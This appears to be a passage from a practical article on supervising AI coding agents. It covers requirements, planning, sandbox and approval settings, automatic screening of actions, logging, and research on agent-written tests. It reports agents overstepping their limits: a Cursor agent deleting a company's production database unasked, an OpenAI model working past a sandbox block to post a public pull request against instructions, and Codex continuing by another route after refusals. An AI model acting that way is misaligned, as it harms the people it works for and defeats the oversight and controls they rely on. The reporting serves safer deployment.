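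Most of REAgent's lead over Trae-agent came from the extra rounds. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, REAgent solved 25.7 percent of issues after one round and 34.7 percent after four, while Trae-agent solved 24.7 percent without such rounds. The comparison therefore mixes better requirements with more attempts, much like AutoDev's comparison with a single answer. More attempts don't fully explain the lead, though, because Agentless, another of the alternatives, solved only 24.0 percent with ten rounds. REAgent cost $0.51 per solved issue with one round and $1.47 with four, compared with $1.05 for Trae-agent.

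The information in the document mattered more than its format. Replacing the agent's exploration of the project with a simple text search lowered the success rate by 9.5 points, while removing the fixed headings lowered it by 3.3 points.

More than half of the generated test scripts were wrong, even in the best case. A script counted as correct if it reproduced the bug, passed on the human fix and reported no false errors in existing behaviour. When a model wrote the scripts directly from the issue, 12.97 percent were correct. With REAgent, 23.44 percent were correct after one round and 46.41 percent after four. (Plain averages of the paper's detailed results are slightly lower, at 22.4 and 43.5 percent.) A fix that passes all ten scripts may therefore have satisfied mostly wrong tests, so passing them can't confirm that the fix is right. The scripts still helped the system choose between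 versions, since replacing them with a model's assessment of the document lowered success by 7.7 points.

No person reads the document in REAgent. In practice, the person in charge could treat it as a draft and correct a false assumption by editing a sentence, before any code depends on that assumption.

### Four ways to plan

SWE-agent, a research system from 2024, gave models special commands for searching files, editing and testing. Its lightweight successor, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line and lets it decide what to do next. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified this way. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 9,374 runs on the same benchmark and concluded that the differences between frameworks shrink as models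 improve.

A bare loop is easy to set up, but it doesn't require the agent to reproduce a bug or check its fix. SWE-agent and OpenHands, an open-source platform, instruct the model to follow a standard plan of finding the relevant code, reproducing the bug, fixing it, and validating the fix. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) removed this plan from SWE-agent, and all four models they tested solved fewer issues. Two of the models often went straight from reading the code to editing it.

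**Fixed stages.** Agentless, another early system, locates the fault, generates a fix and validates it, in an order set by the scaffold rather than the model. This is cheap. In the REAgent experiments with DeepSeek-V3.2, Agentless cost $0.42 per solved issue, well under half as much as Trae-agent, and solved 21.7 percent of issues, compared with 24.7 percent for Trae-agent. But mistakes carry forward, so if the first stage picks the wrong file, the next one repairs the wrong file.

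A badly chosen plan can also do harm. Liu and colleagues found that SWE-agent did worse overall with a plan that left out reproduction or validation than with no plan. Part of the difference came from one model, DeepSeek-R1, which began producing badly formed commands in 349 runs when the reproduction step was missing. With the full plan, the agent sometimes wrote a wrong reproduction test and kept changing its fix to pass it. It solved those issues when it had no plan and skipped that step. The four models tested are fairly old, so newer ones may react differently.

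**A person approves a written plan.** In the plan mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the model cannot edit files until the engineer accepts its plan. A sample plan in Anthropic's training material lists the files that will change, the order of work, the risks, and the tests that will check the result. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar read-only mode in which the agent can also ask questions. For the refund task, the owner might notice that the plan enforces the 200-euro limit only on the web page, so a request sent directly to the server would bypass it. The owner can correct the plan in a minute, before the agent writes any code.

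Reviewing a plan takes the reviewer's time and delays the start of work. The plan can also be incomplete, because it contains only what the agent found. When Liu and colleagues added a planning phase to three models on TiGanEval, the success rate stayed at 3.1 percent for one and fell for the others, from 21.9 to 17.2 percent and from 25.0 to 21.9 percent. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a partial plan. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) likewise reports no consistent gain from telling three GPT models to plan first. The TiGanEval experiment shows that a plan doesn't make up for missing requirements, but it provides little evidence about the value of human approval, because no person reviewed the plans.

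A plan that looks thorough may still fail. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports a weak correlation, at most 0.181, between judged plan quality and success. The tasks were simulated household chores, so the result may not apply to code, but it is a reason to compare a plan with the acceptance criteria line by line. The constraints deserve the most attention because agents may miss them. In the runs that Zhou and colleagues examined, Claude Code covered 79.7 percent of the reference points on where to make the change, but only 41.6 percent of those on constraints and validation.

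AutoDev's scheduler only decided which agent's turn it was. A lead agent divides the task into parts, gives each part to another agent with its own instructions and conversation, and combines the results. OpenAI lets Codex users define agents for such roles, each with its own instructions and settings.

Several agents can finish sooner than one, but each has to read the relevant parts of the project again, and someone has to merge their work. The typical failure is that the parts don't work together. For example, if one agent writes the payment code in cents and another writes the approval rule in euros, each part can pass its own tests, but together they send every refund above 2 euros to a manager instead of only those above 200. The lead agent should therefore decide shared details such as units before it divides the work, and at least one test should run the whole refund from request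 to payment. Using several agents works better for separate tasks, such as the refund email and the approval page, than for two changes to the same function. A fair comparison with one agent would give both arrangements the same number of tokens.

### Keeping a long run on course

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long run fills it, the scaffold typically replaces older messages with a summary. The summary may record that refunds were added but omit the instruction not to change the delivery fee. The agent then works without that constraint, and someone reading only the latest messages wouldn't notice.

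Files in the project survive this. The criteria can stay in one file that the agent rereads after each summary, and a second file can hold its notes and a task list:

```
[x] record refunds on the order    test_refund_record
[x] refuse to exceed amount paid   test_refund_total
[ ] manager limit of 200 euros     test_refund_limit
[ ] approval page                  test_approval_page
Note: all amounts are in cents.
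```

Repeating the plan during a run also helps. When Liu and colleagues reinserted SWE-agent's standard plan into the conversation every five steps, success rates improved across the models, and the agents went into irrelevant parts of the project less often.

Agents that work in parallel need separate copies of the files, or they will overwrite each other's edits. Git provides these as worktrees, extra working folders that share one project history. The Codex app has settings for preparing them. A worktree separates only the files, so two agents that use the same test database can still affect each other's results. The full test suite has to run again after each merge, because changes that pass separately can fail when combined.

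Every item in the task list names a test, and the agent ticks the item off when that test passes. This is more reliable than the agent's impression of its progress, especially after a summary has removed the details, but it works only if the test contains the right cases. If `test_refund_limit` checks only a single refund of 500 euros, the agent can tick off the item while employees can still split a refund to avoid the manager. The three cases from the owner's policy should be in that test before the agent starts on the item, and the agent should not be able to change them.

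## Limiting and supervising what the agent does

The shop owner can tell the agent not to edit the refund tests, but the model may lose that instruction during a long run. If the agent's account doesn't have permission to change those files, any attempt to edit them will fail. So the person in charge has to decide which rules the software around the model should enforce and which can stay as instructions.

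Codex has two controls for this, according to OpenAI. The sandbox mode sets what commands can technically do, such as where they can write and whether they can reach the network. The approval policy sets when the agent must ask a person before acting. (AutoDev's permissions file could only allow a command or forbid it.) For the refund task, reasonable settings might be:

| Choice | Setting | What it prevents | What it costs |
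|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The agent writes only in its own copy of the project, and cannot change the owner's test cases. | Damage to other projects, or to the tests that define the task | If one of those tests is wrong, the agent has to report it and wait. |
| Commands | Build, test and local Git commands run freely, without administrator rights. | Changes to the machine itself | A person has to install system software. |
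| Network | Off during the run | Uploads of code or customer data, and hidden instructions in web pages | The agent can't look up documentation or add a package. |
| Credentials | Dummy keys only | Real refunds, emails and deletions | Some bugs appear only with the real service. |
| Approval | A person approves new packages and any push to the shared project. | Consequential steps that nobody wanted | The run waits for an answer. |
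| Logs | The scaffold records every command, result and approval where the agent can't edit them. | Changes that nobody can explain afterwards | Logs take up space and may contain secrets. |
| Stopping | The run ends after two hours, at a spending limit, or after repeated refusals. | Endless retries | It may end a run that was close to success. |

The first and third rows are close to Codex's default settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and, on a local machine, can typically write only to the current workspace.

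Instructions still help, because a sandbox can permit actions that the owner doesn't want. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark that counts unrequested actions on harmless tasks, with about 7,500 runs across four agent products. Claude Code took such actions in 0.0 percent of runs when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1 percent when the researchers removed that statement. Adding a sentence such as "change only the refund module and its tests" takes almost no effort.

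It isn't enough for anything valuable, though. *SNARE* (2026) used harmless-looking tasks designed to provoke unauthorised actions, and about one in five (19.51 percent) did. The rate is probably lower in ordinary work, which isn't designed to provoke them. In one task, the user asked only to move a database from an old layout to a new one, and all four agents exposed the production credentials, which they couldn't have done without access to them.

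### Why tests need real privileges

To test refunds properly, the agent has to install packages, start a database, create and delete tables, and run the shop's server. If the sandbox is too restrictive, the installation fails or the database doesn't start, and the tests stop before they reach the refund code. The agent may then replace the database with a simulation that accepts anything, or finish without testing its change. A looser sandbox may let the tests reach the live database. Many test suites empty their tables before each run, so if the project's settings point to that database, the first run deletes the shop's orders.

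A test is a program, and an agent that can write and run one can do almost anything its account can do, so restricting commands by name does little to limit the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) similarly treats standing rules that allow any Python command as practically equivalent to allowing every command. The limits therefore have to apply to the environment in which the tests run.

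Setting up that environment takes work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. The cloud version of Codex reduces this work with a setup phase, which can use the network to install the specified packages before the agent starts.

For the shop, this Docker configuration starts a disposable database:

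```yaml
services:
  test-db:
    image: postgres:17
    environment:
      POSTGRES_DB: shop_test
      POSTGRES_USER: agent
      POSTGRES_PASSWORD: only-for-tests
    tmpfs:
      - /var/lib/postgresql/data
```

The last two lines keep the data in memory, so it disappears when the container stops. The agent also gets these settings:

```
DATABASE_URL=postgresql://agent:only-for-tests@test-db/shop_test
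PAYMENT_URL=http://fake-payments:8080
PAYMENT_KEY=dummy-key
```

A setup script can load a few invented orders, including one with 150 euros already refunded. The agent can then delete every table without harm, and the real payment service would reject the dummy key. This protection fails if the live password is in another file the agent can read, so the owner should check the whole environment, including the home folder, for credentials.

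A fake payment service may accept a request that the real one would refuse, and invented orders lack the oddities of real ones, so tests that use them can miss faults. Before release, someone should run a few refunds through the payment provider's own test account. Copying the live orders into the test database would make the data more realistic, but it would also give the agent access to customers' details.

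### What people do when an agent asks

The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40 percent.

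Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That's plausible, but an agent that runs without asking for approval also gives users more to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A model sorted these reasons, and Anthropic's staff could not read the sessions to check its sorting.

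Anthropic reports that Claude Code users who still receive permission prompts approve 97 percent of them, but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. Most permission requests are for harmless commands, so the high approval rate could be correct. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that users do exercise judgement when a decision is worth their attention.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. So a colleague who reads every line of the finished change may still have approved the agent's commands without checking them, and a command can delete data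 or read a password without leaving any trace in the code.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at requests. Testing was the activity for which developers most often gave agents high autonomy, at 53 percent.

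Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skim them and 20.6 percent approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Participants volunteered and described their own habits, so the true level of attention is probably lower. Their firmest limits were on access, with 61.7 percent saying they would never let an agent see sensitive data and 56.1 percent saying they would never give it administrator rights. A sandbox can enforce both limits without asking anyone for approval.

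### Approval fatigue and automatic screening

This decline in attention is usually called approval fatigue. One participant in the study by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of handing over the work. Removing all the prompts is risky without a sandbox. Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, recalls that Codex users on Windows once had to choose between approving nearly every command and giving the agent full access.

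In automatic screening, another model examines each proposed action, lets routine ones through, and blocks risky ones or passes them to a person. OpenAI keeps this decision separate from the main agent because an agent trying to finish its task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and in August 2026 made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans.

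Anthropic supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so having a person check those commands as well would have added very little protection.

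The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and developers on a live project would probably refuse more often, but the gap is too large for this to explain all of it. Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepts that screening is better than constant prompts but points to the 11 percent of dangerous commands that it missed. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

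*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports less favourable results from a smaller independent experiment. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a general assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of those seven. Participants with automatic screening saw 10 prompts instead of 18, but blocked slightly less, 53.9 percent. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group that decided on every action. They set most of their rules to "ask" and then approved the actions when prompted.

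The screening in this experiment correctly sent all seven unwanted actions to a person, but people then approved almost half of them. In Anthropic's experiment, a block by the classifier counted as the result. Fewer prompts may reduce fatigue (a session of about 11 minutes is too short to show that), but they don't make a person recognise an action that goes beyond the task. For the refund work, it makes sense to let routine commands run inside the sandbox and block access to live systems outright. The owner then has only a few requests to review, each with a plain description of what will change and whether it can be undone.

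### Two incidents

In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that the trouble began with an error in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the hosting provider Railway's version of events. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that covered the whole Railway account, and Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion at once. The backups were on the same volume as the live data.

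The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway later recovered the data. It now delays deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions from its dashboard, so that customers can undo them. It also promised to make it clearer what each token can access. The founder of PocketOS blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision, and the facts support him. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion whatever the model decided, and a backup with another provider would have shortened the outage.

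The other case involved much tighter controls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for very long periods, which the company was testing internally. In one evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. It kept trying for about an hour until it got past the sandbox's block on outside access, then opened a public pull request. Earlier models had given up at the same point.

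OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions. The company paused access to the model, turned the failures into new evaluations, and trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the model's full sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. Checking single actions had not been enough, because in another case each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to a result OpenAI would not have approved. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It published no rates, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the monitor is.

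People can easily give an agent conflicting instructions by accident. If the shop's contributor guide requires a pull request for every finished change, but the owner wants the refund work kept private, the task description should specify which rule applies.

### Logs and stopping rules

After an incident, someone has to work out what the agent did and why. OpenAI uses its Codex logs for this when security software flags unusual activity on an employee's machine. The logs contain the original request, the tool activity and its results, the approval decisions and any network blocks, which helps the security team tell a harmless mistake from a real threat. Only 20 percent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues log or audit agent actions, although 57.9 percent of the respondents in the study by Salerno and colleagues want a lasting record. The log should keep the full output of each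 command, not only the shortened version that the model reads.

Limits on time and money are simple to set, but they don't show whether an agent is working on the wrong thing. Repeated blocked actions are a better sign of that. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session.

An agent can also work around a refusal. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the original limit. Users often want the agent to find an alternative, for example when it can finish without a password it asked for. The owner should therefore give the reason for a refusal, because "do not contact the live payment service by any means" rules out more than a "no" to one command. If the agent tries again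 anyway, the owner should end the run, save the log, and replace any real credential that the agent could have read.

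## How agents use tests while they work

An agent working on the delivery bug can use tests in three ways. It can run the shop's two existing tests, mainly to catch regressions. It can write a reproduction test, which turns the customer's complaint into code by charging for an order of exactly 50 euros and expecting free delivery. Or it can write a throwaway script to see what the code does:

```python
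for total in (49.99, 50, 50.01):
    print(total, shipping_fee(total))
```

This script prints fees of 5, 5 and 0 for the faulty function, so the limit lies just above 50. The script has no assertion, so a wrong fee can't make it fail, and the model has to check the printed fees itself.

### Why a reproduction test should fail first

A reproduction test should fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, so the agent has to run it on both. If the agent has edited the code but not committed the change, Git can set the repair aside for a moment:

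```
git stash push -- fees.py    # remove the repair
pytest test_fee_at_50.py     # should fail
git stash pop                # restore the repair
pytest test_fee_at_50.py     # should pass
```

| Old code | Repaired code | What it usually means | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The repair changed the behaviour that the test checks. | The test expects a fee of 0 at 50 euros. |
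| Fails | Fails | The repair doesn't work, or the test is wrong. | The agent edited a copy of the function that the shop doesn't use. |
| Passes | Passes | The test never touched the bug. | The test uses an order of 80 euros. |
| Passes | Fails | The repair broke something, or the test treats the bug as correct. | The test expects a fee of 5 at 50 euros. |

The reason for the first failure matters too. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes failures that expose the defect from those caused by a test that doesn't compile or a broken environment. Suppose the agent's repair moves the limit into a new constant, `FREE_FROM`, and the agent's test imports that constant. The test fails on the old code because the constant doesn't exist there, and passes on the new code even if the comparison is still wrong. Someone who sees only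 that the test failed and then passed would think it had reproduced the defect.

Even a proper failure followed by a pass is only limited evidence that the code is correct. If the agent changes the condition to `total > 49`, the test at 50 euros and both older tests pass, but an order of 49.50 euros now ships free. A second assertion, that an order of 49.99 euros still costs 5 euros to ship, would catch this.

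### How six models tested

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests*, by Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one behind HumanEval), is the largest study of this behaviour. It covers 5,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 3,000 were public runs in which six models each attempted every task once, using the lightweight scaffold mini-SWE-agent. The standard prompt advised the models to test edge cases but otherwise left testing up to them.

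| Model | Tasks solved (percent) | Tasks with a new test file (percent) | Test files per task, where there were any | Test runs per solved task | Test runs per unsolved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4 | 83.6 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 62.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | too few | too few |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4 | 97.6 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
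| MiniMax M2 | 61.0 | 98.6 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0 | 88.4 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it scored within three points of the best model. It may still have tested its work, because the researchers counted only Python files with test-like names that an agent wrote in full. They missed checks typed into the command line and runs of the project's own tests.

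When agents did write test files, they wrote the first one about 40 percent of the way through the run and the last one about 80 percent through. On unsolved tasks, test writing spanned 43 percent of the steps, compared with 38 percent on solved tasks, and agents ran their new tests 6.45 times, compared with 4.82. This is probably because hard tasks need more attempts, so the figures don't suggest that testing made agents fail. About a fifth of the test runs ended with an error code, which can come from a failed test, a setup problem or another command in the same step.

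Most of these files worked more like the throwaway script than a test. Across the five models that wrote enough of them, Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 statements that print a value and 8,796 assertions, or about five to one. For each model, 70 to 78 percent of the prints showed results, intermediate values or the contents of objects. More than half of the assertions compared a result with one exact expected value.

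An agent that says it tested its change may only have printed some values and found them plausible. Printing values is a reasonable way to understand unfamiliar code, but it leaves no check that someone else can rerun and that would fail if the code were wrong.

### Asking for more tests, or for fewer

Comparing models can't show whether writing tests helps, because the models differ in many other ways. Chen and colleagues therefore reran four of them on the same 500 tasks with changed prompts. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file that runs. For Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, they removed the advice about edge cases and told the models not to write new test files or scripts.

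| Model | New instruction | Tasks where test writing changed as asked (percent) | Solved, old and new prompt | 95% interval for the change (points) | Change in input tokens (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test | 93.2 | 359, 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test | 36.8 | 371, 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0 | 317, 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0 |
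| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6 | 300, 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9 |

None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Some of these results would probably change in any repeat run with the same prompt.

The savings for Kimi and DeepSeek are clear. Kimi made 35 percent fewer calls to the model, and each call was shorter, probably because fewer test files and less test output had built up in the conversation.

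These results don't show that tests are useless. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and the old and new runs partly used different versions of the scaffold. The intervals are also consistent with real losses, ranging from a loss of 32 tasks to a gain of 6 for Kimi and from a loss of 29 to a gain of 11 for DeepSeek. All the agents could still run the project's existing tests, and Kimi kept writing test files on about 30 percent of the tasks despite the instruction. The benchmark also scores only the repair, so an agent gets no credit for writing a test that would protect the project for years.

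On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek actually stopped writing test files, it gained 28 successes and lost 49. This hints at a real loss, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because this group started with more successes to lose. DeepSeek's original runs had succeeded 63 percent of the time with test files, compared with 40 percent without.

### Using reproduction tests to choose between repairs

The agents in that study worked on one repair at a time. Tests can be more useful when an agent produces several candidate repairs and has to pick one.

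Much of the earlier research examined only whether a model can write a valid reproduction test. The two main benchmarks, SWT-Bench and TDD-Bench, check whether a test fails before the human fix and passes after it. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) report 276 tasks in SWT-Bench Lite and 449 in TDD-Bench Verified in *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection*. While working, an agent has no human fix to check its tests against, so newer studies examine whether those tests can distinguish correct repairs from incorrect ones.

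Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, used reproduction tests to guide the whole search. Their system tries up to eight combinations of a place in the code and a way to repair it. For each candidate, it runs the agent's reproduction test with the repair and again with the repair removed:

- If the test passes with the repair and fails without it, the candidate scores 1.0. It scores 1.2 if the project's existing tests also pass and the reproduction test runs the changed lines.
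- If the test passes with the repair but the other run gives no usable result, the candidate scores 0.3.
- If the test passes both times, the candidate scores 0 and the system gives up on that place in the code.

A score of 1.0 or more ends the search. This method solved 52.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8 percent for a version that always made eight attempts, and took less than half as many steps. When the researchers skipped running the test on the unrepaired code, the result fell to 47.4 percent, so nearly all of the advantage depended on seeing the test fail there.

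A general request to check the work did much worse. In this condition, the prompt told the agent to assume that its repair was wrong and audit it up to three times. At least 78 percent of the audits changed no code. The agent solved 36.8 percent of the tasks and used 4.6 times as many steps as a single attempt without audits, which solved 37.8 percent.

These experiments used Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model much weaker than Claude Opus 4.5. Stronger models may gain less, because more of their first attempts are right. Mohsin and colleagues also developed their method on the same 500 tasks.

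Stronger models still write unreliable tests. For *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 candidate repairs from agent runs on 619 tasks and used the official tests to label each one right or wrong. They then ran agent-written tests on every repair. Tests by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.57 percent of the wrong repairs but accepted only 50.20 percent of the right ones. Tests by Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 74.12 percent of the wrong repairs and accepted 76.47 percent of the right ones. Even the best agent's tests reproduced the bug and judged every repair correctly on only 9.21 percent of the tasks. That standard is strict because each task had an average of 133 repairs, and Lu and colleagues had also removed the bugs that were easy to reproduce.

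Tests often reject correct repairs because they require behavior that nobody asked for. In one issue, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting listed several addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test also required an error when the setting was empty. This extra requirement, which the issue doesn't mention, made the test reject a correct repair.

Such tests are more useful for choosing among several candidate repairs than for judging a single one. Suppose an agent has ten candidates, three of them right, and its tests perform at GPT-5.6 Sol's average rates. The tests would accept about 1.5 of the right repairs and at most 0.8 of the wrong ones, raising the share of right repairs from 30 percent to about 65 percent. With a single candidate, the same tests would reject a right repair half the time, and the agent might then change code that already worked.

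A wrong test can also mislead an agent that receives it at the start. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, gave an agent based on GPT-5-mini reproduction tests written by other systems, and compared the results with runs on the same tasks without a test. They also created plausible but wrong repairs that failed the human-written test, and counted how many passed each reproduction test.

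| Test given to the agent | Cases | Solved without it (percent) | Solved with it (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid on the human fix, and accepts few wrong repairs | 552 | 67.3 | 75.8 |
| Valid on the human fix, but accepts many wrong repairs | 552 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
| Not valid on the human fix | 474 | 44.5 | 40.9 |

A strict test helped considerably, a loose one made no difference, and an invalid one did harm. Invalid tests are common. Kuang and colleagues found that most of the test scripts REAgent generated were wrong. It is therefore worth taking a minute to check the expected value in a reproduction test before the agent starts working towards it.

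### Does it help to write the test first?

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test, adds just enough code to make it pass, and then tidies up the code. Agents have a further reason to work in this order, because a test written before the repair can't copy the repair's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found such copying when one agent wrote both in the same run. The test and the repair were both wrong in 19.9 percent of cases, compared with the 10.6 percent expected if their errors were independent. The agent had apparently misread the issue and carried that mistake into both.

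Simply telling an agent to write the test first has produced little benefit so far. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) ran a small model on 100 tasks with and without test-first instructions in its prompt, and it solved 31 percent either way. In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) compared asking an agent only for a repair with asking it to also write a test, either before the repair, after it, or in whichever order it chose. All four instructions led to a plausible repair for a similar number of bugs, but letting the agent choose the order most often produced both a plausible repair and a plausible test for the same bug.

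Tan and colleagues found that writing the test before editing any code helped only when the agent also strengthened the test afterwards. Their system, CoHarden, writes the test first and repairs the code. It then creates faulty variants of the repair and strengthens the test against those that pass it.

| Version of CoHarden | Tasks solved (percent) |
|---|---|
| Test first, then strengthening | 69.4 |
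| Strengthening only | 62.4 |
| Test first only | 61.0 |
| Neither | 61.4 |

Early tests are often loose, which may be why writing them before the code made no difference unless they were also strengthened. An agent can write `assert shipping_fee(50) == 0` first and then write the condition `total > 49`, which passes the test but also waives the fee on an order of 49.50.

Alonso and colleagues also report that the share of previously passing tests that failed after the agent's change rose from 6.08 percent under the ordinary prompt to 9.94 percent under the test-first prompt. They suggest that the long test-first instructions crowded out useful context and led the small model to attempt larger changes. But 603 of the 799 failures under the test-first prompt came from three tasks in which the agent's change broke every existing test. The share of changes that broke at least one test rose only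 slightly, from 30 to 33 percent.

They had more success with a file listing which existing tests belong to which part of the code. When the agent had this list and a short instruction to run the relevant tests, the failure rate fell to 1.82 percent, and the agent solved 29 percent of the tasks. This result also depends heavily on one task, which accounts for 322 of the 562 failures under the ordinary prompt but only 12 with the list. Without that task, failures still fell from 240 to 143. Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests, and larger models may need less help finding the right tests, but such a list is easy to provide.

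### When asking for tests is worth the cost

If Kimi's loss of 13 tasks was a real effect, each extra task it solved with test writing took about 12.6 million input tokens, twelve times its average of roughly 1.05 million per solved task. DeepSeek's figures give a similar ratio. The extra tokens can still be worthwhile if a failed attempt would take up an hour of a developer's time, but not for a change that someone can check at a glance.

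Strengthening the tests also costs money. CoHarden with GPT-5-mini cost $0.84 per task, compared with $0.39 for the same agent when it wrote only a repair, and solved 69.4 percent of tasks instead of 58.9 percent. That comes to about $4.30 per additional solved task. With Claude Opus 4.5, each additional solved task cost about $52, measured against an agent that wrote a repair and a test together.

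On this evidence, a general request for more tests is hard to justify. A single reproduction test is worth asking for when a bug has a clear symptom and the right result is known from a source other than the code. For the delivery bug, the request could be:

```
Before you edit anything, write one test for the reported bug.
An order of exactly 50 euros must cost 0 to deliver, and an
order of 49.99 must cost 5. These values come from our terms.
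Run the test and show that it fails because of the fee, not
because of an import or setup error.
After the repair, run it again with all tests for fees.py.
```

This adds one short file and two test runs, and gives the owner a result she can repeat. Generating several repairs and filtering them with tests makes sense for harder bugs, where the first attempt is often wrong. For a spelling correction or a renamed variable, the existing tests are enough. The agent can write print scripts whenever it needs to understand the code, but the owner shouldn't count them as tests.

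## Judging the tests an agent adds to a project

The reproduction test for the delivery bug was easy to judge because both of its expected values came from the shop's terms. But agents often add dozens of tests, and a reviewer can't tell from passing results and high coverage whether those tests would catch a mistake. One way to find out is to make a few mistakes in the code on purpose and see whether the tests fail.

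### Four planted faults in `is_bored`

Suppose an agent adds this test for `is_bored`, the function from the AutoDev paper that counts sentences beginning with "I" and a space:

```python
def test_is_bored():
    assert is_bored("Hello world") == 0
    assert is_bored("The sky is blue. The sun is shining. "
                    "I love this weather") == 1
    assert is_bored("I am bored. This is boring!") == 1
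```

The test runs every line of the function, so coverage is 100 percent. Now plant four faults, one at a time, and run the test on each faulty version:

| Planted fault | Changed code | Does the test fail? | Extra text that exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exclamation mark no longer ends a sentence. | `[.?]\s*` | No | "Hello! I am bored." should give 1 and gives 0. |
| A question mark no longer ends a sentence. | `[.!]\s*` | No | "Really? I am bored." should give 1 and gives 0. |
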